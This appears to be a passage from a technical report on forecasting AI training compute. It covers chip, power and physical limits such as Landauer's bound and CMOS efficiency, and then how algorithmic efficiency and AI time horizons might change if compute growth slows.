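OpenAI's plans also imply fast growth, though a little slower than before. The company internally forecasts that its capacity will reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold in each of the two previous years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

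### Chips and memory

Chipmakers print the finest patterns on advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Europe 2031 assumes there will be about 700 of these machines by 2031. If all of them made AI chips, their output from 2026 to 2031 could fill data centres with a total capacity of 780 to 870 gigawatts. But some of that output will go to phones and other products, and shortages of fast memory or of packaging (the step that joins processor and memory in one unit) may limit AI capacity further. The scenario therefore projects about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2031.

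This forecast still requires almost half of all EUV capacity to go to AI. In a 2025 forum discussion of *Slowdown After 2028*, a commenter estimated that AI took only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer of AI chips. Raising that share to half would multiply AI chip output 5- to 10-fold without new factories, but this can happen only once. After that, output can grow only as fast as chipmakers build factories and improve their chips.

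Memory may be the tighter limit for some uses. It now makes up nearly two thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But at least one forecast has overestimated this limit before. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk reported that the speed of ordinary memory had risen 30-fold in 20 years, while chip arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster. It calculated that training compute could grow only 3-fold by 2030 if that trend continued and developers kept the time spent on memory access within bounds. The article mentioned stacked high-bandwidth memory as a possible solution but doubted that it could raise speeds much faster. Yet only two years after GPT-4's release, Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. Forecasts based on one scarce component should allow for engineers finding ways around it.

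### Construction times

Larger projects take longer to build, and investors usually want to see the returns on one project before they pay for one ten times its size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from September 2025, estimates the delays at each scale:

| Main constraint | Compute investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
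| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The essay concludes from these figures that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI's compute was then worth more than $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but the added delays would push it to around 2035.

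That delay is uncertain, and the essay is inconsistent about its size. Its main estimate is a year for each tenfold increase, but a later passage starts from eight months and describes four months as plausible. Developments since then have been faster than the essay predicted. It predicted that Meta's Hyperion data centre would be completed in late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. OpenAI's compute spending was set to triple in 2026 rather than grow 2.2-fold. Gigawatt-scale sites take about 2.1 years to build, near the bottom of the range in the table. Not enough time has passed to observe the longest delays, which are for new chip factories.

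### Dated forecasts of a slowdown

*Slowdown After 2028* makes the simplest argument that budgets will limit the growth of compute. GPT-4's training system in 2022 performed 7.2 × 10^18 operations per second at peak. The system under construction for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was to reach about 1.1 × 10^21 in 2026. Performance would thus grow about 3.55-fold a year, with higher spending contributing at least 2.35-fold. Abilene was to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. *Slowdown After 2028* considers the first figure borderline plausible and the second impossible unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, compute would grow only as fast as performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold growth from 2022 to 2028 would take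 another 22 years.

Commenters questioned the final rate. One pointed out that chip designers' profit margins should collapse in a slump, making compute cheaper. The author calculated that this would shorten the 22 years by at most about 2.8 years. The same commenter proposed that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware performance 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold in total. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

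The choice between 1.4 and 1.56 matters less than the assumption that spending stops, which looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That much revenue could pay for one or two further steps.

| Forecast | Expected growth | Main assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Slowdown After 2028*, 2025 | Largest system: 3.55-fold a year, then 1.4-fold from about 2029 | Spending stops rising |
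| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | World stock: 2.25-fold a year through 2027 | Chips improve 1.35-fold and production grows 1.65-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | Trillion-dollar cluster around 2035 instead of 2030 | Each tenfold increase adds a year |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading laboratories slow from about 4-fold to the industry's pace within a few years | They run out of chips to take from others |
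| Europe 2031, 2026 | World capacity: 2.2-fold a year now, 1.25-fold by 2031 | EUV machines limit production |

Of these estimates, only the one from AI Futures Project can already be checked against later data. It put growth at 2.25-fold, which was somewhat too low, since the stock grew 2.6-fold in the following year.

The last row measures capacity in gigawatts. If operations per watt keep rising 1.4-fold a year, 1.25-fold growth in gigawatts means 1.75-fold growth in compute. Europe 2031 compares its rates with historical growth of 3.4-fold, which is closer to estimates for computing capacity than for power. Part of the slowdown it describes may therefore come from a change of unit.

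### Landauer's limit

Beyond the 2030s, growth depends increasingly on the energy efficiency of chips. The physicist Rolf Landauer published his limit in 1961, and the simplest way to derive it uses a memory that consists of a single gas molecule in a box. If the molecule is in the left half, the bit is 0, and if it is in the right half, the bit is 1. To erase the bit, someone has to bring the molecule into the left half without knowing where it started. A piston can do this by slowly pushing in from the right until it has halved the volume. At temperature T, the molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V on the piston, where V is the volume and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^(−23) joules per kelvin. The work is

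W = ∫ (kT/V) dV from V/2 to V = kT ln 2

The molecule has the same energy afterwards, because the temperature has not changed, so all the work leaves the box as heat. The result holds for any memory. Erasure halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, and by the second law of thermodynamics the surroundings must gain at least as much. At room temperature (300 kelvins), the minimum is

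1.38 × 10^(−23) × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules per bit

One joule is therefore enough to erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. A colder chip would need less energy per bit, but refrigerating it would use at least as much energy as it saved.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that Forethought calls rough, converts the limit on bit erasures per joule into a limit on operations per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought adds a little for intermediate steps and rounds to 10 erasures per operation, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Forethought estimates that today's chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves room for efficiency to grow by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

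Forethought's present-day figure is somewhat high for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which at 700 watts is 2.8 × 10^12 per joule. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. If such a chip draws 1,000 watts, it performs 5 × 10^12 operations per joule at 8 bits and 10^13 at 4 bits. Forethought's figure fits 4-bit arithmetic on a recent chip, while its limit assumes 8 bits. Starting from the H100 at 8 bits, the distance to the limit is 7.0 orders of magnitude, and counting the whole data centre's power adds 0.3. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about how close any real device could come to the limit.

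### Why ordinary transistors stop much earlier

Nearly all chips use a technology called CMOS, which stores each bit as electric charge and turns most of that energy into heat whenever the bit changes. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far it can improve. They added up the energy for switching transistors and the energy for charging the wires between them:

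energy per operation = Q × N + c × L × N × V²

Q is the energy per switch, N the number of transistors switched (and wires charged) per operation, c the electrical capacitance of a metre of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. For each quantity they chose a range of values that the best possible future chip might reach:

| Quantity | Range | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^(−20) to 10^(−18) joules | Reliable switching needs far more than Landauer's minimum |
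| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | A multiplier needs about 300 transistors, and chips add control circuits |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^(−11) to 2 × 10^(−10) farads | It has barely changed since 2007 |
| Wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | It shrinks with the transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Chips now use about 0.7 |

If each quantity is set to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, switching takes 1.7 × 10^(−19) × 300, or 5.2 × 10^(−17) joules per operation. The wires take 6.3 × 10^(−11) × 4.9 × 10^(−8) × 300 × 0.06, or 5.5 × 10^(−17) joules. Together they allow about 9 × 10^15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew many random combinations of values and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10^15, because the larger of the two energies makes up most of each total.

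Two features of ordinary circuits explain most of the gap to Landauer's limit. First, random thermal motion would often flip switches running at Landauer's energy, so reliable operation takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. Second, a circuit loses information at its inner gates as well as at its output. An 8-bit multiplication needs about four times the circuitry of a 4-bit one, so if the 4-bit one switches at least 30 transistors, the 8-bit one switches at least 120. Even if each switch used only Landauer's energy, that would allow only about 3 × 10^18 operations per joule, a tenth of Forethought's limit.

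The CMOS paper gives kT ln 2 at 300 kelvins as 4 × 10^(−21) joules, but that is the value of kT. The error hardly matters, because the range for the energy per switch spans a factor of more than 30.

To compare their limit with the H100, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy per operation rises with the square of the number of bits. The limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits then becomes 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so efficiency could still improve 207-fold. They give this estimate a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so one standard deviation either way spans about 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

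A forecaster has to compare today's chip and the limit at the same precision. Dividing the 4-bit limit by the H100's 16-bit efficiency gives 3,400-fold, but a factor of 16 comes from the difference in number format. The 207-fold margin at 16-bit precision is also shrinking. If a Blackwell chip draws 1,000 watts, it is already 1.8 times as efficient as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, which leaves room for about a 115-fold improvement.

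### What moving data costs

The CMOS estimate counts only the short wires inside the unit that does the arithmetic. Real chips also have to fetch the numbers. Ho and colleagues collected typical energy costs, here in picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

| Action | Energy |
| --- | --- |
| One 16-bit operation | about 0.15 picojoules |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 picojoules |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1 to 10 picojoules |
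| Reading one bit from main memory | about 5 picojoules |

Reading a single 16-bit number from main memory therefore takes about 80 picojoules, the same energy as 530 operations. A chip has to use each number hundreds of times before the energy spent fetching it is small per operation. Training large models allows this, because the chip applies the same parameters to many tokens at once. Generating text for a few users allows much less reuse.

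Dividing the H100's total power of 700 watts by its 989 trillion operations per second gives 0.71 picojoules per operation. Arithmetic uses only about a fifth of that energy, while moving data and controlling the chip use much of the rest. Unless designers can reduce the energy for these tasks along with the energy for arithmetic, real chips will stop improving before they reach the 200-fold estimate. Optical links and circuits that compute inside the memory could help, but the estimate excludes both.

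### What reversible computing could change

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate loses some because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs. A reversible gate keeps enough extra output to recover its inputs, so there is no physical minimum to the energy it uses. After a calculation, a reversible computer can copy the answer and then run the steps backwards, which clears the intermediate results without losing information.

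A reversible circuit must also recover the electrical energy in its transistors and wires. Adiabatic switching does this by charging and discharging the circuit slowly, so that less of the energy turns into heat. But slower switching means fewer operations per second, and running steps backwards adds operations. Reversible computing would therefore ease the limit on energy, but a laboratory would need more chips to do the same work in the same time.

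Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require a substantial redesign of chips and is very hard to do in digital CMOS. Forethought says it could raise the ceiling but doesn't estimate how far. A forecast for the next two decades can reasonably give it little weight, but it means that 6.5 orders of magnitude is not a firm upper bound in a forecast of ultimate limits.

### How long the physical margins last

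The time until efficiency reaches a limit is

years = ln(room for improvement) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

At 40% growth a year, a 200-fold margin lasts ln 200 ÷ ln 1.4, or 16 years, and 6.5 orders of magnitude last 44 years. The 40% rate is an assumption, close to the 1.4-fold annual growth implied by the records for single data centres. Ho and colleagues cite a slower rate from a longer record, a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics chips over 15 years, or 29% a year.

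| Limit | At 40% a year | At 29% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CMOS, 200-fold | 16 years | 21 years |
| Landauer, 6.5 orders of magnitude | 44 years | 58 years |

The first margin starts from the H100, so its 16 years run from about 2023 to 2039. A change of one standard deviation in the CMOS estimate moves the end date about five years either way. Progress will probably slow before reaching the limit, since the last improvements tend to be the hardest. The 44-year estimate relies on a successor to CMOS arriving in time and improving just as quickly, and there is no evidence yet that this will happen.

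Compute could keep getting cheaper for a while after chips reach the CMOS limit. Ho and colleagues calculate that five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000 in 2023, a tenth of the chip's price. Cheaper manufacturing could therefore cut costs severalfold before electricity became the main expense.

### Room for more chips

Forethought estimates that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth. It puts AI chips' share of the world's electricity use at 0.1% to 0.3% and assumes that this share could rise 100-fold. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases would allow 300,000-fold growth, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5. Solar collectors in space that captured the Sun's whole output would add about 9 more.

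These figures estimate what energy would allow and by design exclude human constraints such as regulation, so they are a poor guide to how quickly anyone could build so much. The starting share is also out of date. AI now has 30 gigawatts of capacity and uses up to about 1% of the world's electricity, so its share can rise only 10- to 30-fold before it reaches Forethought's ceiling of 10% to 30%. Europe 2031 projects 370 gigawatts in 2031, which would equal about a tenth of today's generation. Most of the remaining room for growth then depends on expanding the world's energy supply. If AI's power capacity grew 1.25-fold a year, the rate Europe 2031 projects for 2031, growing by 5 orders of magnitude would take about 52 years.

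### Which limit binds first

Limits on money and chip production will almost certainly end the 4- to 5-fold annual growth in compute before physical limits do, most likely between 2027 and 2031. By then, training runs will have reached their maximum useful length, the leading laboratories will have taken much of the share of chips available to them, and budgets will be too large to triple every year. Electricity shortages could slow growth sooner in some places, but there is no sign of this at the largest sites so far. The CMOS limit comes later, around 2040, and would remove a gain of 30% to 40% a year when overall growth has already slowed.

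Physical limits would soon matter only if supply somehow kept up with 5-fold annual growth in training compute. Ten more years of that growth would multiply training compute by about 10 million, using up all 7 orders of magnitude that Forethought allows for better CMOS chips and more of them on Earth. Using a larger share of the world's chips for a single run could add to that total.

More plausibly, training compute will grow 4-fold a year through 2028, 2.3-fold a year through 2031 and 1.5-fold a year after that. The largest run would then grow from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to about 3 × 10^28 in 2028, 4 × 10^29 in 2031 and 2 × 10^30 in 2035. Uninterrupted 5-fold annual growth would give 5 × 10^33 in 2035, about 2,500 times as much. The rates after 2028 are judgments based on the forecasts above, and a commercial boom or a collapse in investment could shift the slowdown by several years.

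## Projecting efficiency gains when training compute slows or stops

On the projection at the end of the previous section, training compute is still growing in 2035, but only 1.5-fold a year instead of 5-fold. A slowdown like this does not undo efficiency gains that developers already have. A laboratory that has learned to balance parameters and data, or to train a mixture-of-experts model, keeps the saving in every later run of the same size. The slowdown affects how fast the multiplier grows from then on, so a forecast has to split that growth into its sources:

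growth of the multiplier = d + s × growth of training compute

Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly factor. The term d is the contribution of new discoveries, and s measures how strongly the gain from existing methods depends on scale.

The value of s comes from the exponents α (old method) and β (new method) in the section on testing for scale dependence. If the forecaster projects the old method's compute, s is 1 − α/β. Most forecasts project the compute developers will use with the new method, in which case s is β/α − 1.

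### Three cases for compute growth

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the gain of modern Transformers over LSTMs grows by 63% a year with no new discoveries, so d is zero. The current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the growth of training compute at 4.1-fold a year, which gives

s = ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1 = 0.35

The table applies s = 0.35 to three rates of compute growth. Halving a logarithmic growth rate means taking the square root of the yearly factor, so halving 4.1-fold yearly growth gives about 2.0-fold.

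| Yearly growth of training compute | Gain over LSTMs | Effective compute, LSTM as reference | Effective compute, modern Transformer as reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1-fold | 1.63-fold | 6.7-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 2.0-fold | 1.28-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.0-fold |
| None | None | None | None |

A slowdown seems to reduce progress in two ways when the LSTM is the reference, because both compute and the efficiency multiplier grow more slowly. If the modern Transformer is the reference instead, only the slower growth in compute reduces progress. Both columns describe the same models, so the extra loss comes from the choice of reference.

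The predicted error is also the same with either reference. If the Transformer's exponent β is 0.10, the LSTM's exponent α is 0.10 ÷ 1.35, or 0.074. At 4.1-fold growth, the Transformer's error above the floor is multiplied by 4.1^(−0.10) each year, a fall of 13%. The LSTM's is multiplied by 6.7^(−0.074), also a fall of 13%. Under the slowdown, both calculations give a fall of 7%. The results differ only if the forecaster mixes the two references. Putting the 6.7-fold growth into the Transformer's curve, for example, would give a fall of 17%.

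A slowdown, then, removes only the compute itself for methods already in use, but it can also reduce the gains from methods not yet found. Suppose a future method saves 2-fold at today's scale, and its gain grows with compute to the power of 0.1, about the rate for mixture-of-experts models. It would save 3.2-fold in runs 100 times larger, but the saving would stay at 2-fold if runs stopped growing.

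### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Based on the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Forethought reports that efficiency relative to an LSTM improved 21,400-fold along the historical path of training compute, but would have improved only 155-fold if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought dates both gains to 2017–2025, which means that efficiency doubled every 7 months on the historical path and would have doubled every 13 months at fixed compute.

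Gundlach, the paper's lead author, dates the gain at fixed compute differently in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreading the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023. For the same period, the first version of the paper gives a total gain of 6,930-fold on the historical path.

| Period | Compute | Total gain | Gain per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017–2025 | Historical path | 21,400-fold | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
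| 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155-fold | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| 2012–2023 | Historical path | 6,930-fold | 2.2-fold | 10 months |
| 2012–2023 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | 155-fold | 1.6-fold | 18 months |

The dates used change the yearly rates a great deal but have little effect on the share of the total gain achieved at fixed compute. Measured in orders of magnitude, that share is 51% in one period and 57% in the other.

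The 155-fold figure is uncertain. The first version of the paper also gives a 20-fold gain over ten years at 10^18 FLOP, less than its projected 32-fold gain from hardware. The revised version halves the total for 2023 to 3,360-fold. If the gain at fixed compute stayed at 155-fold, its share of the total would rise to 62%.

Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. According to Gundlach, the experiments imply a gain of 2.85-fold from 2019 to 2023, after the switch, or 1.3-fold a year. A constant d therefore averages long periods of slow progress with rare jumps. Ten years at 1.3-fold a year would give a 14-fold gain, and another change as large as the Transformer could multiply that many times over.

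The comparison shows how efficiency progresses when compute is small, not when it is constant, so it does not imply that a halt in compute growth today would cut efficiency progress in half. If a laboratory had been able to use about 10^23 FLOP for its largest run every year since 2017, roughly the paper's estimate for a leading model in 2025, and had adopted the same methods as everyone else, its efficiency would have risen by the full 21,400-fold without any growth in compute. This is because the Transformer's advantage at that scale was large from the start. Forethought notes that each level of compute has its own doubling time for efficiency. Today's largest runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and no one has measured the rate of efficiency progress at that scale.

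### A competition at a fixed model size

Gundlach checked the fixed-compute rate against the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024. Contestants train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. The main contest allows about 124 million active parameters, similar to the smallest GPT-2, and everyone trains on the same text. Each record comes with its code and training log, so the competition documents small-scale progress unusually well.

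Gundlach used AI models to estimate the FLOP each record used. Almost all of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, while better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold. From GPT-2 in 2019 to 2026, efficiency rose 1.61-fold a year, or about 30-fold in total. Better data, and better use of it, might add another tenfold gain, which would raise the yearly rate to about 2.2-fold. That tenfold gain is much less certain, because OpenAI published few details of GPT-2's training.

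The 1.61-fold rate is close to the 1.58-fold rate at 10^18 FLOP, but Gundlach calls the match suspicious. For 2019 to 2023, which both estimates cover, the speedrun rate implies a 6.77-fold gain, while the paper's experiments imply only a 2.85-fold gain. Gundlach suspects that some speedrun tricks work only for small models, that contestants have tuned their methods to the contest, and that the experiments missed some real innovations.

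Still, the competition shows that people can keep finding efficiency gains without training a larger model. Contestants can borrow ideas that others developed with more compute, though, so we can't infer from the competition what would happen if compute stopped growing everywhere.

### Methods that look weak in small tests

Scale also affects whether researchers notice a good method. According to the first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and more than 100-fold at 10^23. A method with a smaller advantage could look useless or even harmful in a small-scale test.

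Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed by 1.2-fold at 10^19 FLOP, and this gain grows in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.1. Researchers have spent years tuning the standard method and only days on the new one, so they pursue new methods only if the measured gain is at least 1.5-fold. They would reject this one at 10^19 FLOP but pursue it at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, since (1.5 ÷ 1.2)^10 is 9.3. In a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the gain would be about 7-fold.

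Forethought argues that larger experiments therefore reduce the skill researchers need to recognise a good idea. In its example, nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold, which would still be too large a gain for anyone to miss.

If training runs stopped growing, researchers would lose this help in finding methods that pay off only at still larger scales. But the example suggests that a modestly larger test can be enough to reveal a good method, so capping only the size of the largest run should do little harm to discovery.

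### Why scale dependence can raise or lower the forecast

Scale dependence suggests that progress at constant compute will be slower than historical rates. If part of the measured progress came from growing compute, the rest is a better guide to progress without that growth. Forethought accepts that progress could slow in this way.

Forethought also gives an argument for faster progress. It compares discoveries to a series of pools, each of which opens once training runs reach a certain size and is then gradually explored by researchers. If the pools differ, the number of useful methods at 10^18 FLOP is weak evidence about the number at 10^27 or 10^32. A halt at a very high level of compute could leave researchers with a large pool they had barely begun to explore. In that case, AI systems that automated research might speed up progress sharply even without more chips, a scenario that forecasters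 call a software intelligence explosion.

Forethought supports this by pointing out that the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. The analogy makes large pools at high compute conceivable but gives no estimate of their size. The argument mainly justifies a wider range for d, with a higher upper end if compute stops growing at a high level, and gives less reason to move the central estimate.

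### Caps on training runs

The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit AI development by capping the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends a maximum of 10^24 FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, which would steadily weaken the cap, so it also proposes restricting research on algorithms. Forethought replies that if most past gains depended on growing compute, the cap would stay effective for longer and there would be less need to restrict research.

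How much longer depends on the rate of progress under the cap. The largest runs today use 500 times as much compute as the cap would allow. The time until a capped run could match them is ln 500 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor:

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | Time until a capped run matches today's largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10-fold | Anson Ho's guess, including post-training | 2.7 years |
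| 3-fold | Assumption in the proposed agreement | 5.7 years |
| 1.58-fold | Pretraining methods at 10^18 FLOP | 14 years |
| 1.3-fold | The same, after the switch to Transformers | 24 years |

The last two rows overstate how much the cap would slow progress, because they leave out better data and post-training, which could both continue to improve under it. Developers might also distil larger models that already existed when the cap took effect. Forethought's argument is sound for pretraining loss, the part of progress its evidence covers. Forethought believes post-training gains probably depend on scale too, but says the evidence is not conclusive.

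Other plans would slow algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. In one of these, the AI 2040 scenario, which Forethought also discusses, training runs grow from 10^26 FLOP now to 10^32 in 2035. Forethought expects slowing algorithmic progress to be difficult, because each increase in scale makes overlooked methods easier to notice. Over those six orders of magnitude, an unused method's advantage would grow 4-fold if it scales as compute to the power of 0.1, and about 130-fold with the exponent of 0.35 from the LSTM comparison.

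### A year with little growth in training compute

In the 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year although training compute hardly grew. This is rough evidence against the view that most progress came from running a few old inventions at larger scale, since progress should then have slowed noticeably. Ho thinks better data is a more plausible explanation, but allows that better data could itself help more at larger scale.

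Ho also doubts that the LSTM comparison can be extrapolated from such small runs, so an s of 0.35 may not hold for frontier models, even in the past.

This observation covers only one year, and only the largest training runs stopped growing. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was still rising quickly, so researchers could run more experiments, and reasoning models used more compute to answer each question. The observation is good evidence that progress can continue for a while when the largest run stops growing, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if the total supply of chips stopped growing.

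### Projected delays in AI time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives a more pessimistic forecast, using a model in which discoveries depend entirely on compute. It projects METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

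Their model has two parts. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of an algorithmic multiplier A and training compute C. The multiplier grows through experiments, which use experiment compute E:

Y ∝ (A·C)^γ

growth of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^b

The division by A^b means that ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. For A to keep growing at a steady rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^b, which requires

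growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of E

If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, the horizon's growth is then proportional to theirs:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/b) × growth of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months. Unlike the formula at the start of this section, the model has no separate d term that continues during a slowdown, because discoveries in the model also depend on growing experiment compute. Adding an s term would double-count progress, since A already stands for all algorithmic progress.

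Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the model, that the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute within a model family. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models they used span about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after they corrected for the balance of parameters and data. The estimated γ was 0.454, so with the same algorithms, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon about 2.8-fold.

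This test supports the link between training compute and the horizon, but it does not test the link between experiment compute and discoveries, which Whitfill and colleagues assume. They acknowledge that this assumption is disputable and rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start. The fitted lines also flatten slightly at the top.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, then extends them at the final year's growth rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

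| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
| --- | --- |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress they require comes after it begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 on the old trend arrives one year late, and one due at the start of 2032 arrives four years late.

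The delays depend on how the benefit of extra compute changes with scale. When Whitfill and colleagues assumed that this benefit declines, as the flattening suggests, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Accounting for growth in the number of researchers made less difference. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

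The type of limit matters more. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI. In the model, if only training compute stopped growing, the horizon would keep 0.95 ÷ 1.95, or 49%, of its growth. If experiment compute stopped growing as well, the proportional formula would give no growth, but that is only the eventual result, because a fixed stock of chips can still run new experiments every year. Suppose A had been growing 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, and assume for this example that b is 1. After both kinds of compute stopped growing, A would still grow 2.3-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold over five years, compared with more than 500-fold over five years on the old trend.

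Becker and Whitfill have also each co-written an assessment that leaves more room for fast progress. Becker co-wrote *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon. It predicts that limits on compute will slow the horizon's growth "somewhat" and that more investment in algorithms will partly offset this. In a later research note for METR, Whitfill and a co-author of *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cite the slowdown paper as a reason why capabilities might grow more slowly, and list training compute and experiments among the possible bottlenecks for AI-driven research. But they do not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

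### Worked example: the multiplier in 2035

A forecaster can cover these disagreements by varying how much of software progress depends on the growth of compute. Let h be that share, measured in logarithms. If the multiplier grew by a factor of G a year while compute grew 5-fold, its growth at a new rate of compute growth x is

G^(1 − h + h × ln x ÷ ln 5)

The example uses G = 3 and the path from the previous section, in which compute grows 4-fold a year through 2028, then 2.3-fold a year through 2031 and 1.5-fold a year through 2035.

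| Share that depends on compute growth (h) | 2025–2028 | 2028–2031 | 2031–2035 | Total by 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year | 3.0-fold a year | 59,000-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold a year | 2.3-fold a year | 2.0-fold a year | 4,100-fold |
| 1 | 2.6-fold a year | 1.8-fold a year | 1.3-fold a year | 280-fold |

Physical compute grows about 4,000-fold on this path, so effective compute grows between 1 million-fold and 230 million-fold. The choice of h accounts for the whole range.

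A share of one half is a reasonable default. The bottom row assumes, as Whitfill and colleagues do, that discoveries need growing experiment compute. The year that Ho describes is evidence against applying that assumption when only the largest runs slow. The top row assumes that researchers keep finding improvements at the old pace even though the compute for their experiments grows far more slowly. A forecaster who expects only the largest runs to slow should choose a share below one half, and one who expects the whole chip supply to slow should choose a share above it.

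## Judging whether more research effort can replace missing experiment compute

The forecast of AI time horizons in the previous section assumes that discoveries depend entirely on experiment compute, but researchers might make up for missing compute with better ideas and better-chosen experiments. That possibility matters most if AI systems take over the research, because their number could grow enormously. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI systems reach expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ now.

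### The research production function

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the speed of discovery with this formula:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K,L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. The function F combines K and L into total research effort, and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. With λ = 0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in effort speeds up discovery only tenfold. The model in the previous section has the same form but leaves out labour, and its b equals 1 − φ.

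For F, Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics:

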